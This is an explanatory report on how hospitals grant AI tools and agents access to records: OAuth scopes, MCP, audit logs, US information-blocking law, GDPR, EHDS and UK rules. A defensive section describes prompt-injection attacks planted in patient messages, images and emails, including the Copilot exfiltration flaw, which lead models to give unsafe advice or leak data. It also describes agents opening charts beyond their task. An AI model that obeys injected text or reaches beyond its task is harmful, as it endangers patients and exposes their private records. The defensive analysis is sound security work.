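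Epic's registration rules may encourage developers to request too much data at the start, because Epic does not let them change an app's record once the app is ready for production. A developer who later needs one more data type has to register a new app. But Josh Mandel, one of SMART's designers, said in a 2022 discussion, *Epic app registration*, that in his experience an app with too many scopes could not spread automatically to Epic's hospitals, which would be a reason to request less.

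Programs can also connect to these systems without OAuth. Epic still allows some programs to log in with the username and password of a system-level account. Its guide notes that methods other than OAuth typically lack fine-grained control over data. The hospital should ask the tool vendor which method it uses, because OAuth scopes don't limit a tool that connects another way.

### Missing and unexpected scopes

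Developers often find that a token has fewer scopes than they requested. Tonelli's version 1 app worked, but a nearly identical version 2 app received no access to patient data. His sample request used version 1 endings and left out PKCE, so the error may have been his. Krusling (2025), in *SMART on FHIR scopes trimmed to only "openid fhirUser launch online_access*, reported that his app received only four general scopes whatever it requested, and none of them opens a clinical record. In *SMART launch successful but patient read scope not granted*, a developer requested `patient/*.read` and completed the launch, but the first request for data failed. This failure is consistent with Oracle's refusal to accept the asterisk.

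Other problems start before the launch. Singh (2025) found in *Scopes are present in sandbox but not in sandbox cerner central* that scopes visible in one Oracle system were missing from another. Gjoci (2025) had registered a backend program but could not log in, and asked in *FHIR R4 System App* whether Oracle had to enable system scopes separately.

According to Oracle's guide, an app may not receive a scope it requested because the developer didn't register it, the patient refused it, or the request contains conflicting scopes. For example, if an app requests both the `user/` and `patient/` versions of the same scope, Oracle ignores the `user/` version.

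Forum posts come from people with problems, so they can't be used to estimate how common these failures are. The failures they describe tend to leave the app with too little data. This protects privacy, but it is clinically dangerous for the discharge tool because a missing allergy scope could lead to the same false "no allergies" as a failed request. The tool should compare the granted scopes with its list before it drafts anything, and stop or display a warning if one is missing.

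The opposite error is more serious for privacy. In January 2021, Mandel asked an Epic test server for permission to read and search observations (*SMARTv2 Epic Endpoint*, 2021). The server gave him permission to create vital signs, which he had not requested, and no permission to search. His searches for vital signs worked anyway. He suspected that the server checked only the scopes in the app's registration. Epic's guide now says that both the registration and the request count. This was a test server nearly six years ago, but it shows that a token's list of scopes does not prove what the server will allow.

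### Security tests of health-data interfaces

Published security tests suggest that the weaknesses lie more in the software around the standard than in the standard itself. In *Playing with FHIR* (2021), security researcher Alissa Knight tested FHIR interfaces run by companies that collect records from many providers. With one patient's login, she could reach more than four million patient and clinician records. The servers checked that her token was valid but not that it belonged to the patient whose record she requested, so she could change the patient ID and receive someone else's data.

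Approov, a company that sells security for such interfaces, sponsored the work, and Knight tested only a few of them, so the results do not show how common the flaw is. She found the weaknesses at data-collecting companies and app developers, not in the EHR vendors' own systems. This still matters to a hospital because a tool vendor that copies records to its own server and builds its own interface is in a similar position.

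A 2014 study outside health care, *OAuth Demystified for Mobile Application Developers* (Chen, Pei and colleagues), examined 149 mobile apps that used OAuth and found security faults in 89 of them. PKCE, which was not yet a standard, would prevent some of those faults today, but not the one that Knight found.

In March 2023, the EHR vendor Epic stopped accepting new apps with a combination of settings that let a key stored on a workstation authorise requests for data. Epic says a user might have used the key to bypass the checks on their own access. It recommends a SMART launch instead, because the token then belongs to a particular user.

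The example hospital can test for these flaws in an afternoon with synthetic patients. A tester launches the discharge tool from one patient's chart and uses its token to request another patient's potassium result. Next, the tester gets a token for laboratory results only and uses it to request a note. The last test is a request with an expired token. The server should refuse all three requests. The hospital should repeat the test on any interface that the tool vendor runs itself, and again after each major EHR upgrade.

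## What changes when an AI agent holds the access?

The discharge tool described so far makes the same requests for every patient. Its developers wrote the list of requests, so the hospital can read it before the tool goes live and check it against the log afterwards. An AI agent has no such list, because its model chooses each lookup based on what it has just read. The agent can therefore open different parts of the record for two patients with the same diagnosis.

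Suppose the vendor turns the discharge tool into an agent. It reads in the pneumonia patient's admission note that she once had a bad reaction to a medicine. It searches her older notes for antibiotics and finds the emergency-room note from nine years ago, without fetching the whole chart. An agent can therefore find more of what matters while reading less of the record. But the same search might lead it to her marriage counselling records, and nobody can rule that out by inspecting the program beforehand. The vendor also wants the agent to read messages from nursing homes, book follow-up appointments and send referrals.

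Early agents were much better at reading records than at acting on them. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 300 tasks in a simulated FHIR record system with 100 patients. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 85% of the tasks that involved retrieving information but 54% of those that required an action, such as placing an order. Today's models are far stronger, but a hospital should still test the two abilities separately.

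### The Model Context Protocol

Agents need a way to call other software. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common format for offering tools and data to a language model. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft later adopted it.

The hospital or its vendor runs an MCP server, a program that sits between the agent and the EHR. When the agent starts, the server sends it a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. One tool might search the current patient's notes for a term. These descriptions become part of the model's prompt. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs, and the agent's software sends them to the server. The server turns them into a FHIR request, attaches an access token and passes the EHR's answer back. The agent's software adds the answer to the prompt, and the model decides what to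 do next.

MCP therefore works on top of FHIR and OAuth. FHIR still defines the data format, and the token's scopes still limit which records the EHR will release. MCP also has optional authorisation rules, based on OAuth, that control who may use the MCP server. These rules forbid the server from forwarding the agent's token to another service, so the server needs a separate token for the EHR.

The hospital can use the extra layer to set limits that scopes cannot express. The note-search tool could withhold anything from the addiction clinic, or return only the sentences that mention an allergy, even though the token allows access to the whole note. Such a limit works only if it is in the server's code, because a model may ignore a request in the tool's description. The agent must also have no other route to the EHR, or it could bypass the limit.

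HHS expects agents to connect this way. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the certification rule known as HTI-5, ONC anticipates products that combine FHIR with MCP. It also wants future FHIR interfaces to "move beyond read-only interactions", which would let more programs change records.

### More access than the task needs

An agent that uses a physician's own access can open every chart she can. Hospitals give physicians broad rights because nobody can predict which patient will collapse on which ward. They tolerate the risk partly because a person has limited time and knows that colleagues may review the log. An agent has no such limits. At 20 requests a second and ten requests per chart, an agent with a one-hour token for all her patients could go through 7,200 charts before the token expired.

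An agent asked to "check how we usually handle this" might reasonably search other patients' discharge summaries for examples. The physician has the right to open each of those charts for treatment, but the agent would be opening them for a different purpose, and OAuth does not check the purpose of access.

### Who opened the chart?

Suppose the pneumonia patient complains that someone read her counselling notes. The log shows that her physician opened them, but the physician remembers asking the agent only for a discharge summary. If the agent used the physician's token and the log doesn't record the agent's actions separately, the hospital cannot tell whether the physician was snooping or the agent opened notes it didn't need for the summary. The hospital may discipline an innocent physician, or excuse a guilty one who blames the software.

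Existing standards can record both the agent's name and the name of the person it acts for. An OAuth extension called token exchange, published in 2020, lets a token identify the two separately. FHIR's AuditEvent resource can list several participants in one event and mark which one started it. SMART App Launch does not require either, so the hospital has to ask its EHR vendor whether the agent's name reaches the log.

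The hospital can't tell from names alone why the agent opened a note. It also needs the agent's record of its tool calls, linked to the EHR's log by a shared request number. That record contains PHI and needs the same protection as a prompt log.

### Instructions hidden in a record

A language model receives its instructions and the patient's data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can get text into a record can therefore try to insert instructions for the model, an attack called prompt injection. Many people can do this without breaking into the system, since patients send portal messages and fill in intake forms, and other organisations send letters that staff scan into the chart. A fixed summarising tool that follows such instructions writes a bad draft, but an agent might also send data elsewhere or change an appointment.

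The clearest medical test is *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models across 12 clinical scenarios, and inserted hidden instructions to give unsafe advice into half of the conversations. The models gave that advice in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%). In the most dangerous scenarios, which included drugs such as thalidomide in pregnancy, the attack worked in 33 of 36 conversations. The researchers also tested three of the strongest models of 2025 on one pregnancy scenario. The attack succeeded in all five attempts on two of them and in four of five on the third.

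*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) hid instructions, some too faint for a person to notice, in medical images. All four models tested were vulnerable across 594 attacks and could be led to overlook visible tumours.

These tests show that medical content does not protect a model from attack, but they are a poor guide to how often an attack on a hospital agent would succeed. Lee and colleagues altered the patient's own messages, as malicious software on her computer might, rather than planting text in a chart. None of the models in either study could open other records or send anything out.

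In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's email and files. An attacker could send an email whose text caused Copilot to leak data from those files, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. A discharge agent that reads messages from nursing homes would face much the same risk.

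Newer models resist more of these attacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 5% of the time in one demanding test. When the attacker had ten attempts, at least one succeeded about a third of the time. An attacker who can send messages through a hospital's portal can usually make that many attempts.

### Which defences work?

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that prompt injection can be used to steal data only if an agent has access to private data, is exposed to text from outsiders and can send information out. The discharge agent cannot work without private data, and patient records are full of text from outsiders. The hospital therefore has most to gain from stopping the agent from sending information out.

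The most dependable way to keep an agent from leaking patient data is to block all destinations except a short approved list, as the firewall around the Bonn radiology server does. The block works even if the model has been fooled. Software that inspects outgoing text for PHI is weaker because it misses some identifiers, as de-identification tools do, and because legitimate referrals are also full of PHI. Data can still leak through an approved destination if an attacker has an account there, so the agent should pick recipients from a directory and never take an address from a message.

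Access tokens that are limited to one task and expire quickly are the next most valuable defence, and they also work regardless of what the model does. If an attacker takes control of an agent whose token covers one patient for ten minutes, the agent can reach only that patient's chart. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of agents that handle email, banking and travel, offers some evidence for limiting tools as well. When the model had to choose the tools for its task before it read any outside text, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o fell from more than half to 7.5%. The remaining attacks could succeed with the tools the task required, so an agent that files discharge summaries could still be tricked into filing a false one.

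Google researchers took this idea further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). In their system, one model plans the steps from the user's request alone, and ordinary software then controls where data from outside may go. It solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with a provable guarantee against certain attacks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That drop in completed tasks seems acceptable for a discharge agent. But a plan fixed in advance makes the agent more like the old tool, and such an agent might never have followed the clue to the nine-year-old note.

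Filters that try to recognise malicious text are much less reliable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had stopped almost all attacks in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Read-only access prevents the agent from changing a dose or deleting an allergy from the record, but it doesn't prevent leaks. A misled agent can still put a false statement into a draft that a physician then signs.

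Human approval of writes covers that case only if the reviewer is paying attention. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, and physicians might treat a stream of "Allow?" boxes the same way. People do correct AI when the review is a real part of their job. In Texas, during a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted approval for treatments, the AI approved 62% of requests and clinician review raised that to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The hospital should therefore ask for few approvals and show the physician exactly what will change or who will receive the data.

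After an attack, a separate identity for the agent lets staff find every chart the agent touched, or disable the agent without locking the physician out. The separate identity does not block attacks.

For the example hospital, the defences might combine as follows:

| Step | What the agent's credential allows | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read the current stay | Reading one patient's record for ten minutes | None |
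| Look for old drug reactions | A search tool that returns only matching sentences | None |
| File the draft | Adding a document, without changing or deleting others | Physician edits and signs |
| Book a follow-up | Booking for this patient only | Clerk confirms |
| Send the referral | Sending to nursing homes in the hospital's directory | Physician checks the text and recipient |

With 55 discharges a day, that makes at most 165 approvals across the whole hospital, and the physician already had to sign the summary.

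Some designs put these checks into one shared layer for all of a hospital's agents. Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026) propose such a platform in *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms*, with the privacy rules written as code that every agent must pass through. A single layer is easier to audit than a separate set of rules in each product. But all three work for the company that built the prototype, and they ran it on synthetic data, so their results are weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attacker.

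### May a hospital refuse an agent?

Federal law limits a hospital's ability to keep AI agents out altogether. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 bans information blocking by health-care providers, developers of certified health software, and networks that exchange records. They may not interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information unless another law requires them to or one of ONC's exceptions applies.

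Hospitals face a looser standard than software developers do. A hospital breaks the rule only if it knows that its conduct is unreasonable and likely to interfere. It can then lose three quarters of a year's increase in its Medicare payment rates. A developer breaks the rule if it should have known that its conduct would interfere, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Whether refusal is lawful depends largely on who sends the agent:

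| Who sends the agent | May the hospital refuse? |
|---|---|
| The hospital's own staff or vendor | Yes, it need not deploy any agent |
| The patient | Only under an exception, and HIPAA's right of access also applies |
| Another provider treating the patient | Only under an exception |
| A company with no HIPAA basis for the data | It must refuse |

The privacy exception (45 CFR 171.202) lets a hospital withhold records when a legal condition for sharing them is missing, such as the patient's consent to release addiction-treatment notes. It can also apply when a patient asks the hospital not to share their records. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-3 Final Rule* revised this exception and the one for infeasible requests in 2024.

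A hospital that refuses an agent access would naturally rely on the security exception (45 CFR 171.203). To qualify, the measure must directly protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of health information, address specific risks and apply to everyone without discrimination. The hospital also needs either a written security policy that meets set standards or a case-specific finding that no less restrictive alternative would do.

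A ban on "all AI agents" would be unlikely to meet those conditions, because it treats a read-only agent with a ten-minute token the same as one that holds a password. Suppose the pneumonia patient gives her portal password to an AI assistant and asks it to collect her records. The hospital would have a better case for blocking that login if it offered the assistant a SMART connection instead. It could also disconnect an agent that was overloading the system. Doubts about the AI company's privacy policy would be a weak reason to refuse her assistant, though the hospital may warn her. The November 2026 Privacy Rule amendments strengthen her position because transfers of records to personal health apps will be free, according to Pennic.

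Hospitals have more freedom to refuse an agent when it would change records. Under the infeasibility exception, a hospital may decline an outsider's request to modify health information. An EHR vendor cannot use that exception to refuse its own hospital customer, so if the example hospital wants its agent to file drafts, the vendor needs another reason for refusing.

### The proposal to name AI in the rules

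ONC, then temporarily named ASTP/ONC, tried to address AI agents directly in its December 2025 proposed rule, HTI-5. The definitions of "access" and "use" would have covered automated means, "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems", according to the law firm Reed Smith. ONC also proposed to narrow the infeasibility exception.

The final rule came out on 28 October 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 67916), and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO. ASTP/ONC's proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have amended the information-blocking rules in 45 CFR Part 171. The final rule leaves them unchanged and amends only Parts 170 and 172.

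| | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification criteria removed, out of 60 | 34 | 14 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| The 13 privacy and security criteria | Remove | Kept |
| AI model cards | Remove | Removed |
| AI in the definitions of access and use | Add | Deferred |

The law still covers agents despite the deferral, because the current definition of access refers to the ability or means needed to make information available and does not require a human to do it. A hospital that denied an agent access just because it is automated would be taking a legal risk.

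Enforcement may clarify the point before ONC does. McDermott's *Information Blocking Archives* reports that ONC has been sending notices to software developers and that the HHS inspector general has open investigations. Officials have also said they are concerned about "dominant tech gatekeepers" that use their control of data to hold back competitors.

### The SMART team and the EHR vendors

The strongest advocates of agent access include the team at Boston Children's Hospital that created SMART. SMART Health IT's *Comments on the HTI-5 Proposed Rule (RIN 0955-AA16)* (2026) welcomed the proposed definitions but warned that EHR vendors could still use price to keep agents out. Another exception lets vendors license parts of their technology, and a vendor might demand an extra contract or fee for screens and interfaces that a clinician already uses. The team wants vendors to treat an authorised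 agent like its user and charge only for one more seat plus any real computing cost. It also wants agents authorised by patients to have free access, as patients do.

The team also argues that FHIR interfaces often cover only the standardised part of a record. Certified software must offer a complete export, but that export is often manual and hard to obtain. This complicates the advice to send every agent through the SMART connection, since a patient's agent might get less of her record that way than she can see on her own screen.

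The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, was pleased that ONC took its concerns about the information-blocking proposals seriously and deferred the proposals, but it did not say in its statement what those concerns were. A recent lawsuit shows the kind of arguments a vendor can make. Real Time Medical Systems, an analytics company, used automated programs to collect nursing-home records from PointClickCare's EHR on behalf of the homes. PointClickCare blocked them with on-screen puzzles that nobody could solve, citing security and the load on its system. In March 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order against the blocking because PointClickCare was unlikely to show that an exception to the information-blocking rules covered its conduct.

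That ruling was preliminary, and the programs were simple bots that did not choose what to read. Vendors have a stronger security argument against an agent that a stranger's message can redirect. They also have a commercial reason to make that argument, since several sell their own AI products. Treating agents equally is fair on price but goes too far on security, because an agent could open 7,200 charts in an hour and a physician could not. A vendor could address most of the concern without shutting out competitors by limiting how fast and how many charts every automated user can open, including its own agents.

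### Security criteria and AI model cards

HTI-5 also affects what hospitals can expect from certified EHR software. The proposal would have removed all 13 privacy and security criteria, including audit logs, automatic time-outs, emergency access and multi-factor authentication, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*. The National Law Review reports that ONC thought the criteria had become costly and gave hospitals the false impression that using certified software made them HIPAA-compliant.

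Gayed (2026) reports in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* that ONC kept the privacy and security requirements after most commenters objected to removing them. Providers had warned that they would have to check for each feature themselves, and that vendors might drop some to save money. Small and rural hospitals were the most worried, since they have little power to negotiate such features into a contract. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that ONC kept the requirements. For a hospital that uses agents, the auditing requirement is probably the most important, because without a dependable EHR log the hospital could not check an agent's own account of what it had opened.

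ONC dropped the requirement for AI model cards. From January 2025, EHR vendors had to give users 31 facts about every sepsis alert or other predictive tool in their certified software, including its training data, funding, known risks and performance. They also had to manage each tool's risks. ONC concluded that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the benefits did not justify the cost. Nonalgorithmic notes that a large majority of commenters wanted to keep the cards, some because the real readers were the hospital committees that choose and monitor AI tools.

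Both sides can be right about who read the cards, because a committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis alert has time to study training data and a night-shift physician does not. The commenters' point matters more to a hospital. From 28 December, the committee will get that information only if the hospital asks for it. The example hospital can copy the 31 items into its contracts and require an update with every new model version. For an agent, it should also ask which tools the agent can call, where it can send data, and how often it followed planted instructions in the vendor's own tests, none of which the cards ever covered.

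## How do the rules differ outside the United States?

If the vendor also sells the discharge tool in Germany, England and China, hospitals there may use it to care for their patients, much as HIPAA allows patient data to be used for treatment. The rules differ when data crosses a border or someone wants to train a model on it.

### Health data under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers nearly every organisation that handles information about identifiable people. HIPAA's protection ends when a patient pastes her discharge summary into a consumer chatbot, but the GDPR still imposes duties on the chatbot company.

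Article 9 bans the use of health data unless one of ten conditions applies, and a hospital also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. A public hospital in Germany would usually rely on its public task as the legal basis for the discharge tool. Its Article 9 condition would be the provision of health care, which requires a professional bound by secrecy to take responsibility for the data. Neither requires the patient's consent. The hospital also signs a processing contract with the vendor, which serves much the same purpose as a BAA.

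Some GDPR duties are stricter than HIPAA's. A hospital must limit the data it uses to what is necessary for the purpose, even when one doctor sends data to another for treatment. HIPAA exempts those treatment disclosures from its minimum necessary standard. Under GDPR, a hospital generally has 72 hours to report a breach to its regulator, compared with up to 60 days under HIPAA. It would probably also have to assess an AI tool's privacy risks in writing before using it.

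For training, the usual Article 9 conditions are explicit consent and scientific research under EU or national law. Consent is difficult because a hospital admitting a patient rarely knows which models researchers will want to train in five years. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has issued guidelines on this. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, researchers may ask for consent to each project once they know its purpose, or combine that with a broad consent at the start. Each country can add its own conditions for health data, so an arrangement that is lawful in Germany may not be lawful in France.

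### When is a coded record personal data?

Researchers often replace patients' names with codes and store the key separately, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. European regulators long tended to treat the coded data as personal data no matter who held it. A September 2025 ruling relaxed that position in a case about Banco Popular, a failed bank. An EU agency had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors, then sent some of them in coded form to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the writers.

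The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that coded data is not necessarily personal data for every holder. If the recipient has no realistic way to identify anyone, the data may not be personal data for that recipient. The agency in the case still had to tell people about the transfer of their comments, because that duty depends on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments. The case arose under the data-protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

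Suppose the German hospital sends the vendor 20,000 coded discharge summaries and keeps the key. The summaries are still personal data for the hospital, so it needs a legal basis and has to inform its patients. The vendor could argue that the GDPR does not apply to its copy, but that argument is much weaker for discharge summaries than for short comments about a bank, because the details of an illness can identify a patient even without a name.

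Europe has no equivalent of HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers, so a hospital cannot make data anonymous by working through a checklist. On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation to update its predecessor's 2014 opinion. Covington's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) describes them as still cautious but more structured and practical. Information is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if nobody can identify the person it relates to. The draft takes the Banco Popular ruling into account, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator, the IDPC. The consultation closed on 30 October.

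### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. It would narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that data would not count as personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the people in it. The regulators objected strongly in EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, arguing that the change went well beyond the court's rulings and would leave people with less protection.

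The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council, sided with the regulators on the definition but moved somewhat towards the Commission's position. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would amend fourteen articles of the GDPR and add an Article 29a on pseudonymisation. It also covers recipients who pass coded data to someone able to identify the people in it. Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that, by September, the draft text stated that coded data is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual.

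The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that it includes safeguards under which developers could use sensitive data to train AI. The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before the two could negotiate. National leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, which now looks optimistic. Until there is a deal, the German hospital has to follow the GDPR as it stands.

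### Permits to train on European records

A separate European Union law, Regulation 2025/327, will give AI developers a more direct route to hospital records. It was adopted in February 2025 and creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS). For ordinary care, it will require EHR systems to exchange discharge reports in a common European format from 26 March 2031, so the tool's drafts would need to follow that format.

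The part on research and AI starts two years earlier, on 26 March 2029. Hospitals will have to make records available for approved purposes, which include "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". The work must count as scientific research related to health and aim to benefit patients, clinicians or health administrators. Developing a commercial product can qualify. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising, for setting insurance premiums or for decisions that harm the people concerned.

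The vendor would apply for data to train its next model from a health data access body, a public authority in each member state. The vendor has to show that it needs the data, has the expertise to use it and can prevent misuse. If it wants coded records, it must also explain why anonymous ones would not be enough. The access body has three months to decide and may take three more. Once it has collected the records, it has another two months to make them available. The vendor could therefore wait eight months, plus however long the hospital takes to supply the data.

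The vendor's named staff work on the patients' records in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that logs what they do. The vendor never receives a copy of the records, and its staff may take out only data that is no longer personal. That rule is simple to apply to a table of averages but much harder to apply to a trained model, which can memorise records. Article 73, which governs these environments, does not mention models. The EDPB said in a December 2024 opinion that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's personal data from it is insignificant. An access body would therefore have to test a model for memorisation before releasing it, and few public authorities have experience of such testing.

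The Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set detailed requirements for the secure environments. *EU-Kommission*, a notice on the German research-data site forschungsdaten.info, reports that the Commission was seeking comments on the technical rules for HealthData@EU, the network that will link national systems. Training a large model takes many GPUs, so how useful this route is to AI companies will depend partly on the environments' computing power.

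Patients may opt out at any time without giving a reason, and may opt back in later. Opting out does not affect permits that an access body has already issued. A permit can last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more, so a patient's records could in principle remain in use for almost 20 years after she opts out. Countries may also override the opt-out for public-health bodies and for research of important public interest, under set conditions.

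In the United States, a vendor has to persuade the hospital to share its records. Under the EHDS, the access body decides, and a hospital could not turn down a permit holder merely because the company competes with the hospital's own supplier. The EHDS also leaves other national and EU routes to the data in place.

The simplification proposals do not seem to change the EHDS. Neither the Omnibus nor the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) lists it among the laws to be amended. However, the Omnibus would repeal the Data Governance Act, which several EHDS articles cite, so some of those cross-references would need updating.

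### American-owned clouds in Europe

The GDPR also limits transfers outside the European Economic Area. The simplest legal basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects data well enough. Otherwise the hospital generally needs safeguards such as standard contract clauses. For the United States, an adequacy decision from 2023 covers companies that sign up to the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's top court struck down two earlier EU–US arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. A lower EU court, the General Court, rejected a challenge to the current one in September 2025, and the challenger has appealed.

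The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a cloud provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order, even if the data is stored in Frankfurt or elsewhere abroad. This applies to American companies and can also apply to European companies that do enough business in the United States. The GDPR does not recognise a foreign court's order unless an international agreement supports it, so a provider could have to break one law or the other.

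France has argued longest about US access to health data, in a dispute over its Health Data Hub, a national platform for research on health records. In 2019, without a competitive tender, the government chose Microsoft's Azure cloud to host the platform. A member of the Assemblée nationale set out the criticism in a written question that US authorities could obtain the data under the CLOUD Act, and another question there cited FISA, the US law on foreign intelligence surveillance. Marchandon reports that in December 2023 the French regulator, CNIL, allowed the hosting to continue but refused, because of US law, to approve a permanent transfer of the full national dataset to the platform.

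France then tightened its cloud rules. A 2024 law, known as SREN, requires operators that process sensitive data to choose clouds that prevent access from outside the European legal framework, according to ActuIA's *AI and Health Data*. The national cybersecurity agency's SecNumCloud standard covers this kind of protection. In April 2026 the hub chose Scaleway, a French company, to host its new platform, which should be running between late 2026 and early 2027. Scaleway was still working towards SecNumCloud when it won the contract, according to Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub*.

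Scaleway already held the HDS certificate, which a company must have to host health records for a French hospital. HDS is mainly a security standard and does not exclude American-owned companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all hold it, so a French hospital may be able to run the discharge tool on a cloud that the national hub is leaving.

The American companies reply that they keep European data in Europe, rarely receive relevant orders and challenge orders they consider unlawful. Amazon says that since it began publishing figures in 2020, it has not given the US government any content that business or government customers store outside the United States. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft's legal director for France whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He answered under oath that he could not, but that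 such a transfer had never happened.

They also point to encryption with customer-held keys, but that does not protect a prompt while a cloud model is processing it. The discharge tool is better protected if the vendor deletes the prompt, because an order for stored data then yields nothing. The risk that a US prosecutor will want one German pneumonia patient's summary is very small. The expense of avoiding American providers is easier to justify for a permanent archive on tens of millions of people. A hospital that wants to eliminate the risk can run the model itself, as Bonn does.

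The European Health Data Space (EHDS) lets each EU country decide whether hospitals must store records used for care inside the EU. Countries may also add their own limits on transfers. Health data access bodies must keep personal data in the EU or in a country with an adequacy decision.

### The duty of confidentiality in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so an English hospital also needs a legal basis and a condition for using health data. It must separately respect the common law duty of confidentiality. Under that duty, a clinician may generally disclose confidential information only with consent, under a statute or court order, or for an overriding public interest.

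The law treats consent as implied when a patient's data is used for their own care. Patients expect their hospital to write a discharge summary, and using a tool to help draft it probably falls within that expectation. Training or testing a product falls outside it, so without explicit consent the vendor would usually need either data that does not identify anyone or approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which can set aside the duty of confidentiality for medical purposes.

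A case at the Royal Free hospital in London shows how narrow "own care" is. From 2015 the hospital gave Google's DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to build and test an alert for kidney injury. The hospital argued that the alert was for patient care. In 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data regulator, found that the hospital had broken data-protection law, partly because patients would not have expected their records to be used for testing. An English hospital should therefore test the discharge tool on synthetic charts until it has a proper basis for using real ones.

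NHS England, which runs the health service in England, increasingly gives researchers access to data on its own systems instead of sending them copies. In its Secure Data Environment, which resembles the EHDS model, approved researchers analyse de-identified records, and staff check the results before researchers can export them.

The NHS has a different system for hospitals' daily operations, the NHS Federated Data Platform. In November 2023, NHS England awarded a contract for the platform, worth up to £330 million, to a group led by the American company Palantir. Each hospital has its own section of the platform and decides who may use the data in it, and Palantir may process the data only on the NHS's instructions. In August 2025, the government announced a trial at Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, of an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries and is hosted on the platform.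 An English hospital could therefore find that the NHS has already decided where such a tool runs.

The platform's critics worry about Palantir and about a lack of openness. medConfidential (2025), a campaign group, complained that NHS England had not published the privacy assessments it had promised for the platform. In May 2026 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, urged general practitioners (GPs) in England not to share patient data outside their practices (Tonkin, 2026, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*). This was a tactic in a dispute over the GPs' contract, so it is weak evidence of what GPs think about data. But the BMA's *GPs in England say progress made but government offer is insufficient* also linked the action to public concern about Palantir and to security breaches at UK Biobank, a large research database.

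### The Foresight model

Researchers at University College London and King's College London built Foresight to predict what will happen next in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. They trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. They built Foresight because it could show where early treatment might improve or save lives, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. A national dataset also includes many more people with rare conditions than any one hospital treats.

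The training took place in the Secure Data Environment, so the records did not go to a technology company. The dispute was over permission, because GPs had supplied the data for research on COVID-19 and their representatives learned only later that it had been used to train an AI model. In May 2025 a joint committee of the BMA and the Royal College of GPs wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. RCGP (2025) stated on 4 June that the committee also wanted NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported that NHS England had paused the project and that doctors complained nobody had told them about it.

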